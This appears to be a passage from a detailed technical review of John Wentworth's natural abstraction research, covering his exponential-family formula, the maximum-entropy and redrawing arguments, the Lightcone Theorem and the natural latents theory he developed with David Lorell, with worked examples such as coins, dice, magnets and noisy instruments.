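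That would help with the storage problem that had blocked the experiments, because a program could store a few feature functions g and their weights f instead of whole distributions. In the chair example, the leg has 25 patches with 10 states each, and the summary of the seat consists of three numbers with 10 possible values each. Suppose each patch in the leg has two parents.

| Way of storing the leg's distribution for each summary of the seat | Numbers to store |
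|---|---|
| One entry for every configuration of the leg | 10²⁸ |
| A sparse Bayes net, with a separate table for every summary value | 25 million |
| The exponential form, with no exceptions | 104,000 |

The last row consists of 75,000 numbers for the features, 25,000 for the reference distribution and 4,000 for f and Z. With only 25 patches, the theorem would not guarantee this form, because all of them could be exceptions. But the saving per patch would be the same in a chair divided into many more patches. Most of the saving comes from assuming that the leg is a sparse net once the summary is known. The exponential form reduces the storage further and lets one calculate the summary by adding up local terms.

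Wentworth's second reason came from statistical mechanics, where physicists already describe gases successfully with exponential-family distributions. In a gas at a given temperature, each component of a molecule's velocity follows a normal distribution with mean zero, so the sum of squared velocities contains all the information about the temperature that the velocities provide.

When a reader asked what was good about exponential families, Wentworth answered that they drastically narrow the range of distributions one has to represent. The reader suggested that he wanted agents to reason only in exponential models because those produce nice abstractions. Wentworth's claim was stronger. He thought one could use exponential models for information at a distance in large complex systems without losing generality, and he hoped to show this.

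The theorem assumes that summaries are small rather than proving it, so Wentworth still needed a separate argument against high-dimensional correlations.

### Which variable is which?

The theorem involves many variables X, an unknown Θ, and a small summary G(X) of what X reveals about Θ. Wentworth describes his work on the generalization as "fairly tedious mathematical legwork". At the end he was still not sure how to apply the theorem, because he could match its variables to his picture of information at a distance in more than one way.

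One way is to let X be the patches in the chair's leg and Θ the state of the seat. G(X) is then the kind of summary that the definition of a good abstraction requires, so abstractability would supply the small summary. But the theorem also requires the leg to be a sparse net given the state of the seat, and learning about one part of a system can make other parts dependent on each other. For example, if ten dice are rolled independently, someone who knows that they add up to 35 and sees nine of them can work out the tenth. Similarly, if the seat's state depends on many patches of the leg at once, fixing that state may make those patches depend on one another.

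One can also let X be many separate chunks of a system and Θ the high-level variable that makes them independent, such as the temperature of a gas. This matches Wentworth's rough statement of the theorem better, but a small Θ does not guarantee a small G. Suppose that far-apart instruments have Cauchy errors around the same value θ. Their readings are independent given θ, but they don't follow an exponential family, because no exact summary of the readings is smaller than the readings themselves. The theorem needs both Θ and G to be small, so independence given a small Θ is not enough, though the September report seems to suggest it is.

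The researcher who had questioned Wentworth at length during their travels made the same criticism. He thought most of the result came from assuming that G exists, which is close to assuming the conclusion. He wanted to know why such summaries so often exist and how to find them. In a written exchange that he later published, Wentworth at first took the question to be whether Θ was small. He then agreed that the difference between a small Θ and a small G was a big gap in the theorems, and that he had paid too little attention to it.

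A reader of the July post raised a different doubt about the theorem's purpose. The theorem describes the low-level details given the summary, but people rarely use summaries to predict details. Someone who knows roughly how a friend is sitting and feeling uses this to predict the friend's posture and mood a moment later, not the position of every molecule. This is a fair point about everyday thinking, but Wentworth's program for finding abstractions in a simulation needs the low-level distribution because the simulation consists of low-level variables.

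Based on the Telephone Theorem, Wentworth suspected that the features in the exponent should be the deterministic constraint functions, but he did not prove this. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* says that by March 2023, private conversations with him had left it unclear how relevant the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem was to natural abstractions, and it suggests that readers give the theorem low priority.

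### The formal proof and the approximate version

Leon Lang proved the generalized theorem formally for the March 2023 review *Natural Abstractions*. The reviewers credit Wentworth with a reasonably detailed proof sketch, and Lang's work confirmed that the argument holds, apart from some regularity conditions that still needed clarifying. Lang's version requires only that the distribution, given Θ, is a product of factors that each involve a few variables. This covers Bayes nets and also Markov random fields, such as physicists' models of magnets, in which neighbouring variables influence each other without any arrows between them. Wentworth had not written down the case of Markov random fields, though the reviewers call it an easy consequence of his strategy.

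The review was also more careful about what the theorem implies. A simple summary does not by itself make the low-level distribution simple, and the reviewers note that the theorem suggests an exponential form for abstractions but that no formal theorem establishes it.

Lang's statement, like Wentworth's, assumes that the summary is exactly sufficient, which real summaries are not. Wentworth claimed that this hardly matters because his methods of proof are "smooth", so small violations of the assumptions should lead to only small violations of the conclusion. He gave no bound on the size of the violations, and the review does not prove the claim either.

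The claim doesn't obviously follow from the proof. The slope argument requires the log-odds to change in only D independent directions, but a function can be very close to one with this property and still have quite different slopes. For example, adding tiny, steep ripples to a flat line barely changes its height but changes its slope a lot.

With a million samples from a Cauchy distribution, the probabilities for the centre θ are very close to a normal curve. Two numbers, the best estimate and its uncertainty, then summarise the samples almost perfectly, even though no exact small summary exists. An exponential form fits well over the narrow range of centres that the samples leave plausible, because a smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its peak, but it doesn't fit well over the whole range of possible centres. A precise version of Wentworth's claim would have to specify how close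 the fit must be and over which values of Θ. He would need this version for objects such as chairs, since the abstractions he cares about are approximate.

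## The formula Wentworth proposed for abstractions

By September 2021 Wentworth had one theorem about which information survives over long distances, and another about the form probabilities take when a small summary exists. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* he combined them into a conjecture about how the high-level variables X_H relate to the low-level world X_L:

P[X_L, X_H] = (1/Z) · exp( g(X_H) · Σᵢ fᵢ(X_L) ) · P[X_L | X_H = reference] · P[X_H]

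He called this his "current best guess". He expected all abstractions to follow it roughly, apart from a limited number of exception terms.

One can read the formula from right to left as a recipe. One first draws values for the high-level variables from their own distribution, P[X_H]. One then takes the distribution of the low-level world when the high-level variables are at some fixed reference value, and multiplies the probability of each low-level state by the exponential, which favours some states over others depending on the value of X_H. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wentworth writes Z as if it were a constant, but it must depend on X_H, or the last factor would not be the true distribution of X_H.

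The exponent multiplies two short lists of numbers. The sums of the fᵢ are the features of the low-level state, and g(X_H) gives the weight of each feature. (The letters are the other way round from the July theorem, where g belonged to the data and f to the parameters.)

Each fᵢ depends only on a small neighbourhood of low-level variables. Distant parts of the reference distribution share no information, so all long-range information has to come from the exponential. Wentworth also claimed that the constraint functions of the Telephone Theorem are partial sums of the fᵢ, each taken over one region of the system. He guessed that the weights g(X_H), rather than X_H itself, are normally distributed, based only on "what makes everything behave nicely".

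### Noisy readings and warm atoms

Suppose many instruments measure an unknown quantity θ, each with an independent normal error of variance 1. Up to a constant, the density of one reading x is

exp(−(x − θ)²/2) = exp(−x²/2) · exp(θx) · exp(−θ²/2)

This has the form Wentworth proposed. The first factor is the density when θ = 0, which serves as the reference value. The second is the exponential, with weight g = θ and feature f = x. The third becomes part of Z. With n readings, the exponent becomes θ · Σxᵢ.

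If θ varies normally with variance 1, any two readings have a correlation of 0.5, however far apart the instruments are. Once θ is fixed, the correlation is zero. The average of 10,000 readings in one place is typically within 0.01 of θ, so it differs from the average of another 10,000 readings elsewhere by only about 0.014. This difference shrinks toward zero as the groups grow, so in the limit the two averages obey the deterministic constraint that they are equal. A partial sum gives the constraint function only after dividing by the number of terms, because groups of different sizes have different sums. With θ = 0.7, 10,000 readings sum to about 7,000 and 20,000 readings to about 14,000.

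The other example is the canonical ensemble, which describes a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings at temperature T. A state with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant that converts temperature to energy. The total energy is a sum of local energies, which are the fᵢ, and the weight is −1/kT. A simple case is n atoms that each have energy 0 or 1.

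| Part of the formula | Readings of one quantity | Atoms at one temperature |
|---|---|---|
| High-level variable X_H | θ | T |
| Weight g(X_H) | θ | −1/kT |
| Local feature fᵢ | the reading xᵢ | the energy of atom i |
| Reference distribution | readings centred on 0 | infinite temperature, where both energies are equally likely |
| Z | exp(nθ²/2) | ((1 + exp(−1/kT))/2)ⁿ |

At kT = 1, each atom has energy 1 with a probability of 0.269. The average energy of any 10,000 atoms is then 0.269, give or take 0.004, so someone can work out the temperature from one part of the system and use it to predict another. In general, according to the notebook page *Exponential Families of Probability Measures* (2011), sufficient statistics match quantities that grow with the size of the system, such as energy, and their weights match quantities that do not, such as temperature.

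Wentworth's guess about normal weights fits the first example, because a normal θ makes θ and the readings jointly normal. It can't be exactly right for an ordinary gas. A molecule's energy has no upper limit, so the weight −1/kT must be negative, but a normal distribution always gives positive values some probability. In practice this rarely matters. If a room is at 300 K, give or take 1 K, a positive weight would be at least about 300 standard deviations from the mean.

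### What supported each part

The July theorem provides most of the formula. If the low-level variables X_L are the data and the high-level variables X_H are the parameters, the theorem gives the exponential, the local features, the reference distribution and the exceptions. Multiplying by P[X_H] turns this into a distribution over both levels. The constraint functions from the Telephone Theorem are then candidates for the features. Wentworth pointed out that Gibbs's ensembles already combine the exponential form with features of this kind, since their features are conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and particle count.

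| Part of the conjecture | Support in September 2021 |
|---|---|
| Exponential form with local features | Proved for a sparse Bayes net with a small, exact summary, but not for abstractions in general |
| Few exceptions | Proved under the same conditions |
| No long-range information in the reference distribution | Follows if X_H makes distant parts independent, which the hypothesis assumes |
| Constraint functions are partial sums of the fᵢ | Suggested by the two theorems and by statistical mechanics |
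| Normally distributed weights | A guess |

Wentworth said he had "rough mathematical arguments" for the general form, which used the July theorem and some extra assumptions, but no general proof. He did not list the extra assumptions.

### Coloured cells and magnets

The row of coloured cells illustrated the Telephone Theorem well, but it doesn't fit the formula. If the reference value is red, every cell in the reference distribution is red, and a blue cell has probability zero. When X_H is blue, the exponential would have to raise that probability from zero to one, which no finite exponent can do. The July theorem has the same limitation, since it requires every parameter value to allow the same range of data.

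The formula can approximate perfect copying if we allow rare errors. Suppose each cell independently has the wrong colour one time in a million. Let fᵢ be 1 for a blue cell and −1 for a red one. A weight of zero gives the red row, and a weight of about 13.8 gives the blue row. As the errors become rarer, the weight for the blue row grows without limit. The same problem arises for an isolated box of gas with an exactly fixed energy. The canonical ensemble avoids it by fixing the temperature and letting the energy fluctuate.

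A magnet, modelled as a sheet of atoms whose spins point up or down, shows a different gap. Neighbouring spins have less energy if they point the same way. The spins are independent at infinite temperature, so the infinite-temperature distribution is a valid reference, and the local energies between neighbours are valid features. But below a critical temperature most of the spins line up, and the temperature doesn't determine which way. If 95% of the spins point the majority way, two distant spins share about 0.55 bits of information even when the temperature is known.

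So the formula can hold with temperature as X_H even though temperature is not a complete summary. The long-range information does come from the exponential, as Wentworth wrote, but fixing X_H does not remove it. Repairing this requires noticing that the majority direction is missing, then adding it to X_H and the total spin to the features. A tiny weight on the total spin is enough. In a sheet of a million spins, the total is about +900,000 or −900,000, so a weight of 0.001 favours one direction over the other by a factor of e¹⁸⁰⁰ while barely affecting any single spin.

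### Averages, features and directions

Wentworth listed three open questions about the Telephone Theorem, and the formula was his proposed answer to two of them.

Wentworth's first next step was to find out whether constraints that hold only in the limit are always averages over infinitely many variables, like the average string length in his earlier example. If they are, the key question becomes what is being averaged, and answering it would show what the fᵢ are and how to find them.

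An average can be a sufficient summary in the limit but a poor one at finite size. Suppose 10,000 readings are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and an unknown θ, whose true value is 1. Twice their average is typically off by about 0.006, whereas the largest reading falls short of θ by only about 0.0001. Both approach θ as the number of readings grows, so an average expresses the limiting constraint. But a program that searched only for averages would miss the largest reading, which is a far better summary of a real, finite chunk.

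Wentworth also asked whether distributions have a common form once the constraint functions are known. He suspected that these functions become the features of an exponential family. If so, solving equations to find them would also provide most of the formula, without a separate search for the features.

Wentworth still had to work out how to compress the constraints from all possible sequences of Markov blankets. The formula would build every constraint from one list of local terms. A thousand local terms have about 10³⁰¹ partial sums, but a program would need to store only the thousand terms. This also works if different places need different summaries. In a house where each room has its own temperature, X_H contains one temperature per room, and the energy of a molecule in the kitchen counts only towards the kitchen's feature. The saving shrinks if nearly every direction carries separate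 information, since X_H then becomes large and the July theorem allows many more exceptions.

Wentworth later found another way to avoid separate summaries. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he replaced information at a distance with information that many parts of a system share. This doesn't require choosing a direction.

Wentworth's second planned step was to prove or disprove the general form, and in particular to find out what the exception terms look like. A program would have to store the full distribution of each exception variable, so their number and location matter. He listed these two steps before the algorithm that would find g and the fᵢ in a simulation.

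### Two arguments from maximum entropy

In May 2022 Wentworth returned to the formula in *Maxent and Abstractions*, which he wrote mainly as a reference for people who might want to work on the mathematics. A maximum-entropy ("maxent") distribution is the most uncertain one that satisfies given constraints, usually on averages.

Suppose we know only that a die's rolls average 4.5, whereas a fair die's average 3.5. The maximum-entropy (most uncertain) distribution with this average gives face number x a probability proportional to exp(0.371x), which is 5% for a one and 35% for a six. This distribution has Wentworth's exponential form, with the fair die as the reference distribution, x as the feature and 0.371 as the weight. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) treats maximum entropy and sufficient statistics as two ways to arrive at such distributions.

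On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth said he found the constraints more puzzling than the entropy. He could see why one would assume as little as possible, but not why the useful distributions keep turning out to have constraints on expected values, when one could impose many other kinds. He thought the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem drew attention to this question but did not answer it.

The May post has a partial answer, based on the Telephone Theorem. Let X be the source and M₁, M₂, … the layers around it. What an observer at one layer believes about X is a weighted average of what observers at the previous layer might believe:

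P[X | Mₙ₊₁] = Σ P[X | Mₙ] · P[Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁]

where the sum is over the values of Mₙ. Averaging distributions makes them more uncertain or leaves their uncertainty the same, so entropy tends to rise with distance. And because averaging is a linear operation, Wentworth reasoned that the quantities it conserves should be linear too, which makes them expected values of functions of X. If entropy rises until only the conserved expected values hold it back, the limit is a maximum-entropy distribution.

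Wentworth called this argument hand-wavy and said he had checked the result by computer on small systems. In *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, another LessWrong writer found the conclusion intuitively obvious but thought the most general case would be difficult to prove rigorously.

The conclusion has little content unless a few functions are enough. According to the Telephone Theorem, the observer's whole distribution over X converges, so the expected value of every function of X converges too. Any distribution maximizes entropy subject to all of its own expected values, because no other distribution has all the same ones. In a system with few states, some short list of functions always works, so success there is weak evidence about large systems. Suppose that the first layer measures X with Cauchy error and every later layer copies the first exactly. No information is lost after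 the first layer, but no finite list of functions is enough, as with the Cauchy samples in the July theorem.

Wentworth saw a different shortcoming. The Telephone Theorem describes information passing along a single line of layers, so the argument doesn't show why the features would be sums of local terms.

### Redrawing one variable at a time

The post's other argument is meant to give local terms. It starts with a complete state X⁰ of the system, redraws one variable at random given the current values of all the others, and repeats this with different variables for a very long time. Only quantities recorded in many places survive, because the other copies force each redrawn variable to agree with them. The final state X then depends on X⁰ only through these conserved quantities F.

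Wentworth applied the July theorem with the final state as the data and the initial state as the parameters. This settles which variable plays which role, something he had been unsure about in September. If F is small and the final state, given X⁰, still factors along the original sparse net, the theorem gives

P[X | X⁰] = (1/Z) · exp( λ(X⁰) · Σᵢ fᵢ(Xᵢ, parents of Xᵢ) ) · P[X]

apart from exceptions, which Wentworth dropped for convenience. Here λ does the job of g.

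The last factor is the ordinary distribution of the low-level world, averaged over all high-level values. In September it was the distribution at one reference value. Wentworth argued that one can convert between them by adding at most one number to the summary. His conversion only works if the averaged distribution is a sparse net. The readings of θ don't meet this condition when θ is left out, because the averaged distribution then makes all the readings depend on each other. If there are n readings, dividing this distribution out puts −(Σxᵢ)²/(2(n + 1)) in the exponent. This term contains products of readings from opposite ends of the system, so it isn't a sum of local terms. One can restore sparsity by adding θ to the net as another low-level variable, but then θ has to be an exception.

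Wentworth's argument depends on the claim, which he introduces with "It turns out that", that the final state factors along the original net. This can fail. Suppose two dice are rolled, a third variable records whether their total is above 7, and a fourth copies the third. The record survives the redrawing because the third and fourth variables keep each other fixed. The dice keep changing, but they must agree with the record. If the total is above 7 and one die shows a two, for example, the other must show a six. The dice are therefore dependent, but a distribution that factored along the original net would make them independent, because that net has no link between them.

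Wentworth recognized that, even if the factorization holds, the argument covers only quantities that are conserved under redrawing. These match the long-distance quantities of the Telephone Theorem when conservation is perfect and the distance is infinite. He did not know whether they still match approximately in realistic systems, and he had no efficient way to compute and compare both in a large system.

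When a reader asked what the benefit of a proof would be, Wentworth answered that it would make abstractions much easier to find and calculate with. He also thought the route through the July theorem was awkward, and that a derivation based directly on maximizing entropy would probably give stronger and simpler theorems.

### A failed proof and a weaker version

Later that year Wentworth thought he had a proof. According to the review *Natural Abstractions*, he mentioned it in *The Plan* (2022), an update on his research programme. By the time the review appeared in March 2023, he had told the reviewers that the proof was wrong because of an error in the factorization step. He also put the chance that the whole statement was false at 80%, and said he had no further evidence for it as stated.

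Wentworth's 80% figure applied to the May 2022 version, which made a particular claim about redrawing. The September formula is harder to refute because he claimed only that abstractions follow it roughly and allowed exceptions. The examples of the coloured cells and the magnet rule out strict readings of it, but not a version limited to systems with many noisy parts and a well-chosen X_H.

The formula is also missing from Wentworth's own later account of his foundations. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023), he wrote that the Telephone Theorem had been the main foundation for about a year and a half, and that the next big step was to argue that whatever is conserved at long distances is also conserved by redrawing. This account keeps the part of the May 2022 argument about conserved quantities but not the exponential form.

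Wentworth kept the idea that summaries add up. In a later LessWrong comment, he listed it as one of his main hypotheses: natural summaries are approximately additive across subsystems, much as the energy of a large object is roughly the sum of the energies of its parts. Suppose a system is divided into medium-sized chunks, and the few variables in the gaps between them are ignored. If the chunks are independent given the high-level variables, the log-probability of the whole state is the sum of the log-probabilities of the chunks. This log-probability, as a function of the high-level variables, is a sufficient statistic, so there is always an approximately additive summary.

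Wentworth warned that the approximation was very loose and that the mathematics was not ready. The gaps alone can contain a large share of the variables. With gaps of two variables between cubes, they contain a quarter of all the variables when the cubes are 20 variables wide, and 3% when the cubes are 200 wide.

Additivity is also a much weaker claim than the formula. Readings with Cauchy errors are independent given θ, so their log-probabilities add up exactly, but they still lack the fixed, short list of features that the formula was supposed to provide.

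## The later definition of abstractions as redundant information

Five months after the progress report, Wentworth changed his definition of an abstraction. In 2021 he had defined it as the information about one part of a system that reaches distant parts. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines it as information stored in many places at once. For example, you can find out how fast a gear is turning by measuring almost any patch of its metal, and someone who has never seen a pencil can learn what pencils are like from almost any pencil. The Telephone Theorem led him to this definition, because information that every layer of a long chain carries must be redundant. He worked out the intuitive explanation with gears and pencils afterwards.

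### What survives redrawing

To find the redundant information, Wentworth used the redrawing procedure that he later reused in his maximum-entropy argument. His first example is a collection of human genomes. Suppose we throw away one genome and redraw it given the others. Where the others all agree, the new genome will match them. Where a tenth of them carry a mutation, the new one will carry it with a probability of about 10%. Whatever all the genomes have in common therefore survives any number of redraws, while the peculiarities of the discarded genome are lost.

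*Natural Abstractions* points out that statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. They want the process to lose all trace of its starting point quickly, so that the result is a fair sample, while Wentworth looks for whatever slows this loss.

How quickly redrawing destroys information depends on how reliable the record is. Suppose a coin lands heads and someone writes "H" on a piece of paper. Redrawing the coin given the paper always gives heads, and redrawing the paper given the coin always gives "H", so the information lasts forever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after ten redraws only 0.008 bits about the original toss remain. The arrows in the row of cells faded at the same rate.

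In the other case, 10,000 instruments measure the length of a stick, each with an error of 1 mm. Redrawing the length given the measurements moves it by about 0.01 mm, and redrawing all the measurements moves their average by about the same amount. After 100 rounds the length has drifted by roughly 0.14 mm, and it takes thousands of rounds to drift by a millimetre. More instruments would slow the drift further. The length is never perfectly conserved, but it is a good abstraction over any reasonable number of rounds.

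Wentworth wanted this definition to fix a defect in the Telephone Theorem, which gives a separate summary for every sequence of Markov blankets. If two non-overlapping layers both determine some quantity, redrawing cannot destroy it, because one layer still determines its value while the other changes. This holds for every sequence of layers, so the information that survives redrawing includes all of the Telephone Theorem's summaries.

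He also claimed that fixing this information makes distant parts of the system independent. This claim is less certain because his proof assumes that variables still interact only with their neighbours once the conserved information is fixed. The earlier example of two dice whose total is recorded twice violates this assumption for Bayes nets, since fixing the record makes the dice dependent on each other.

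Finite systems are also a problem, because if every combination of values has some probability, however small, redrawing eventually erases everything. Wentworth therefore had to assume infinitely many variables and work at "physics-level rigor". One reader objected that a finite system conserves nothing, while an infinite one may conserve infinite information, with no reason to expect a small summary. The same reader noted that redrawing depends on someone's probabilities, so two observers with different models of a gear would redraw its patches differently and might get different abstractions. This is awkward for a theory of natural abstractions. He also credited another researcher with pointing out that the pencil example begins with a list of pencils, so someone has already divided the world into objects before the procedure starts.

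### Minimal latents and the Lightcone Theorem

In December 2022 Wentworth posted an approach based on "minimal latents", which does not use redrawing. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model includes to explain its observations, such as the unknown bias of a coin. Many latents can explain the same correlation, since irrelevant detail can always be added to a good explanation. The minimal latent is the one that every other successful explanation contains. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, still use the name informally for the smallest variable that makes the observations independent of one another. This definition works for any collection of variables, finite or infinite, and needs no notion of distance. It also makes the link to other minds direct, because another mind's explanation is itself a latent.

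The drawback is that there may be no minimal latent, as with the two cards whose colours match only nine times in ten.

Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023) used redrawing again, this time without the infinite limits. Suppose each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours, and redrawing goes in rounds, with neighbours never changing in the same round. A redrawn variable depends only on its neighbours' current values, so an influence can travel at most one link per round. After T rounds, no redraw can have influenced two variables more than 2T links apart, so they are exactly independent given the initial state X⁰. After ten rounds on a grid 200 cells across, this holds for every pair more than 20 links apart. The name comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that could have influenced it.

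Redrawing also leaves the system's overall distribution unchanged, so X⁰ is a legitimate latent for the actual system. In a comment, Wentworth compared X⁰ to the bias of a die. All the rolls are independent given the bias, whereas only variables that are far enough apart are independent given X⁰, but the representation is otherwise similar.

The weakness is that X⁰ is as large as the system, so the theorem helps only if a small summary of X⁰ contains everything the final state retains of it. More rounds shrink the summary but increase the distance at which independence begins, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the summary becomes small before the distance becomes too large to be useful. A reader who had followed the mathematics said he still wasn't sure why this was a "foundation" for natural abstraction.

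### Natural latents

Wentworth developed the version that lasted with David Lorell, who had been a sounding board for the Lightcone post. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes natural latents as the product of a year spent distilling the earlier results, and identifies good handling of approximation as the major missing piece.

Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A natural latent Λ satisfies two conditions:

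- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

With more than two parts, all the parts must be independent given Λ, and each part must determine Λ. In the earlier example of two cards with matching colours and independent arrows, the colour is a natural latent. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph satisfies only the second condition, redundancy. Almost any small patch of the bicycle reveals the colour, but the patches also share the lighting and the camera's focus, so they are not independent given the colour alone.

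Real cases satisfy the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε (mediation)

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε (redundancy)

The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy errors are the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part. In the row of coloured cells, the colour is a natural latent between the first cell and the cell ten places along. The redundancy error is zero, and the mediation error is 0.008 bits, all of it from the arrow. Between adjacent cells, the mediation error is 0.531 bits. These errors measure how good an abstraction is at a particular distance, which the Telephone Theorem could not do because it describes only the infinite limit.

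The redundancy condition is also stricter than in 2022, when it was enough to reconstruct a part from all the others together. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) requires any single part to give about the same information as the whole collection. For 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, any 999 rolls reveal the bias almost as well as all 1,000, but a single roll reveals very little. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

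The parts can also be individuals of one kind. According to *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a summary of the general properties of dogs would be a natural latent between individual dogs. This partly answers the critic's 2021 objection that the laws of physics do not conserve windows, because the general properties of windows only need to recur across individual windows.

### A coin and two batches of flips

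Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, all the flips are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Each batch also gives a good estimate of the bias. If the bias is near ½, the share of heads in a batch is typically within √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.016 of it.

But neither batch determines the bias exactly. After seeing one batch, one can still learn half a bit more about the bias from the other, because doubling the data narrows the estimate by a factor of √2. The gain would be the same with a million flips per batch. One batch gives about 4.4 bits about the bias, so an error of half a bit is modest but not negligible.

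Wentworth and Lorell's calculation uses a cruder variable, the median of a batch, which is effectively whether heads or tails came up more often. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other batch's median is only 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to ½. The median therefore satisfies redundancy well, but it is a poor mediator, because two batches of mostly heads still share information about whether the proportion of heads is nearer 55% or 95%.

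One can look for something in between by cutting the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and recording which one the first batch's share of heads falls into. An approximate calculation gives:

| Variable recorded from the first batch | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which half (the median) | 0.06 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Which of 4 intervals | 0.16 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
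| Which of 10 intervals | 0.44 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Which of 15 intervals | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| The exact number of heads | 6.1 | 0 | 6.1 |

Finer intervals capture more of what the batches share, but the batches then indicate different intervals more often. No row comes close to zero. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), a post discussed below, suggested that the first binary digit of a similar coin's bias is a natural latent because either batch reveals it. That digit only records which half the bias is in, and the top row shows that it fails the mediation condition if all biases are equally likely.

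### When one mind's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models may contain completely different latents. The paper asks when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his would also know the value of hers. It makes three assumptions:

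- Alice and Bob agree on how to pick out two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.
- Their models give the same probabilities for every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent satisfies mediation, so it fully explains why the two parts are correlated.

Under these assumptions, Alice has the guarantee if and only if her latent is a natural latent.

The "if" part follows from a theorem that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be Bob's latent and Λ′ Alice's. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Λ′ can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results must agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if they are constant, so Λ′ is constant given Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

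The "only if" part follows because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, as a theory of the mismatched cards could. To be safe, Alice needs a latent that she could compute from either one, which is the redundancy condition.

The approximate version is where the theory improves most on 2021. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers an alternative proof in the language of information theory. For two parts, the bound comes from splitting up the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ:

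H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

The last term is at most the redundancy error for X₁. The other term is what X₁ reveals about Λ′ when Λ is known. Either X₂ contains that information as well, in which case the mediation error limits it, or X₂ leaves it open, in which case the redundancy error for X₂ does. Hence

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε(mediation) + ε(X₁) + ε(X₂)

For the coin, the bias is the mediator and the median of the first batch is the redundant variable. The bias therefore determines the median to within 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits, and the actual error is about 0.04 bits.

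### What became of the 2021 results

An exact natural latent must meet the same condition that the 2021 correspondence theorem required of a minimal explanation U*. The 2025 theorem keeps this condition and adds a bound for cases that only nearly meet it. Under the 2021 theorem, the guarantee failed if the colours of the cards differed even one time in a million. Under the 2025 theorem, if Alice uses the colour of the first card as her explanation, the same mismatch rate leaves at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about that colour, whatever explanation Bob adopts. If the colours differ one time in ten, the bound is 0.47 bits out of one, so Bob's explanation might leave nearly half of the information in Alice's undetermined.

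That fills one of the gaps in Wentworth's argument for a "global ontology", because approximate constraints do give approximate correspondence for two agents who meet the paper's assumptions, but other gaps remain. The error terms cover imperfect mediation and redundancy, but the agents must still agree exactly on the probabilities. This is another form of the 2021 assumption of perfect knowledge, and it is open to the same objection that redrawing depends on the observer. The agents must also agree on how to divide up the world, so the theorem does not explain where the list of pencils comes from. Finally, a translation function may exist but be impractical to compute, as in the encryption example from *Natural Abstractions*, and the paper claims only that translation is possible "in principle".

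The theorem also does not show that any mind will use natural latents, though the paper gives a brief intuitive argument that minds would. A system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel has a reason to keep only the smallest sufficient variable, which is the natural latent if one exists. A system that must not depend on any single input has a reason to track whatever is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell say that convergence was not the main focus of the paper. For the 2021 claim that many kinds of mind learn the same summaries, they give a proof of what would follow if the minds already explained the same data well, and a plausible reason why the minds might prefer the same variables.

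The Telephone Theorem's constraints reappear as the redundancy condition. In one of the paper's examples, the state of a chain after many steps splits into a part that the steps almost certainly conserve and a part that they thoroughly scramble. The conserved part is then an approximate natural latent between the first and last states.

The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem has no such role. In February 2022 Wentworth still thought that the theorem and his result about locality together made calculating abstractions "roughly-tractable", though too slow for the large models where he expected interesting results. The 2025 paper does not use the theorem, and neither the exponential form nor the 2021 formula for abstractions appears there. Nothing has replaced them as a description of the low-level details.

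The new theory also leaves open how large abstractions are. Natural latents don't always exist, and those that do can be very large. In a ribbon cable that copies every signal perfectly, the natural latent between the two ends is the full list of signals.

### A failed proof and a proof by computer

Wentworth and Lorell have used two versions of the redundancy condition. In the deterministic version above, each part determines Λ. The weaker, stochastic version requires only that X₂ add no information about Λ once X₁ is known, and vice versa. The two differ if Λ contains noise. A stochastic natural latent remains one if the result of an unrelated coin toss is added to it, because neither part has any information about the toss. But then Alice's and Bob's latents may include different coin tosses, and neither latent determines the other.

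An earlier paper they wrote for the alignment conference ILLIAD used the stochastic version. In the post introducing its 2025 successor, they called the earlier paper mediocre and blamed "this ugly and confusing caveat on everything". Deterministic natural latents, which Wentworth (2024) had presented in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, were cleaner but seemed less general. In April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one of comparable quality.

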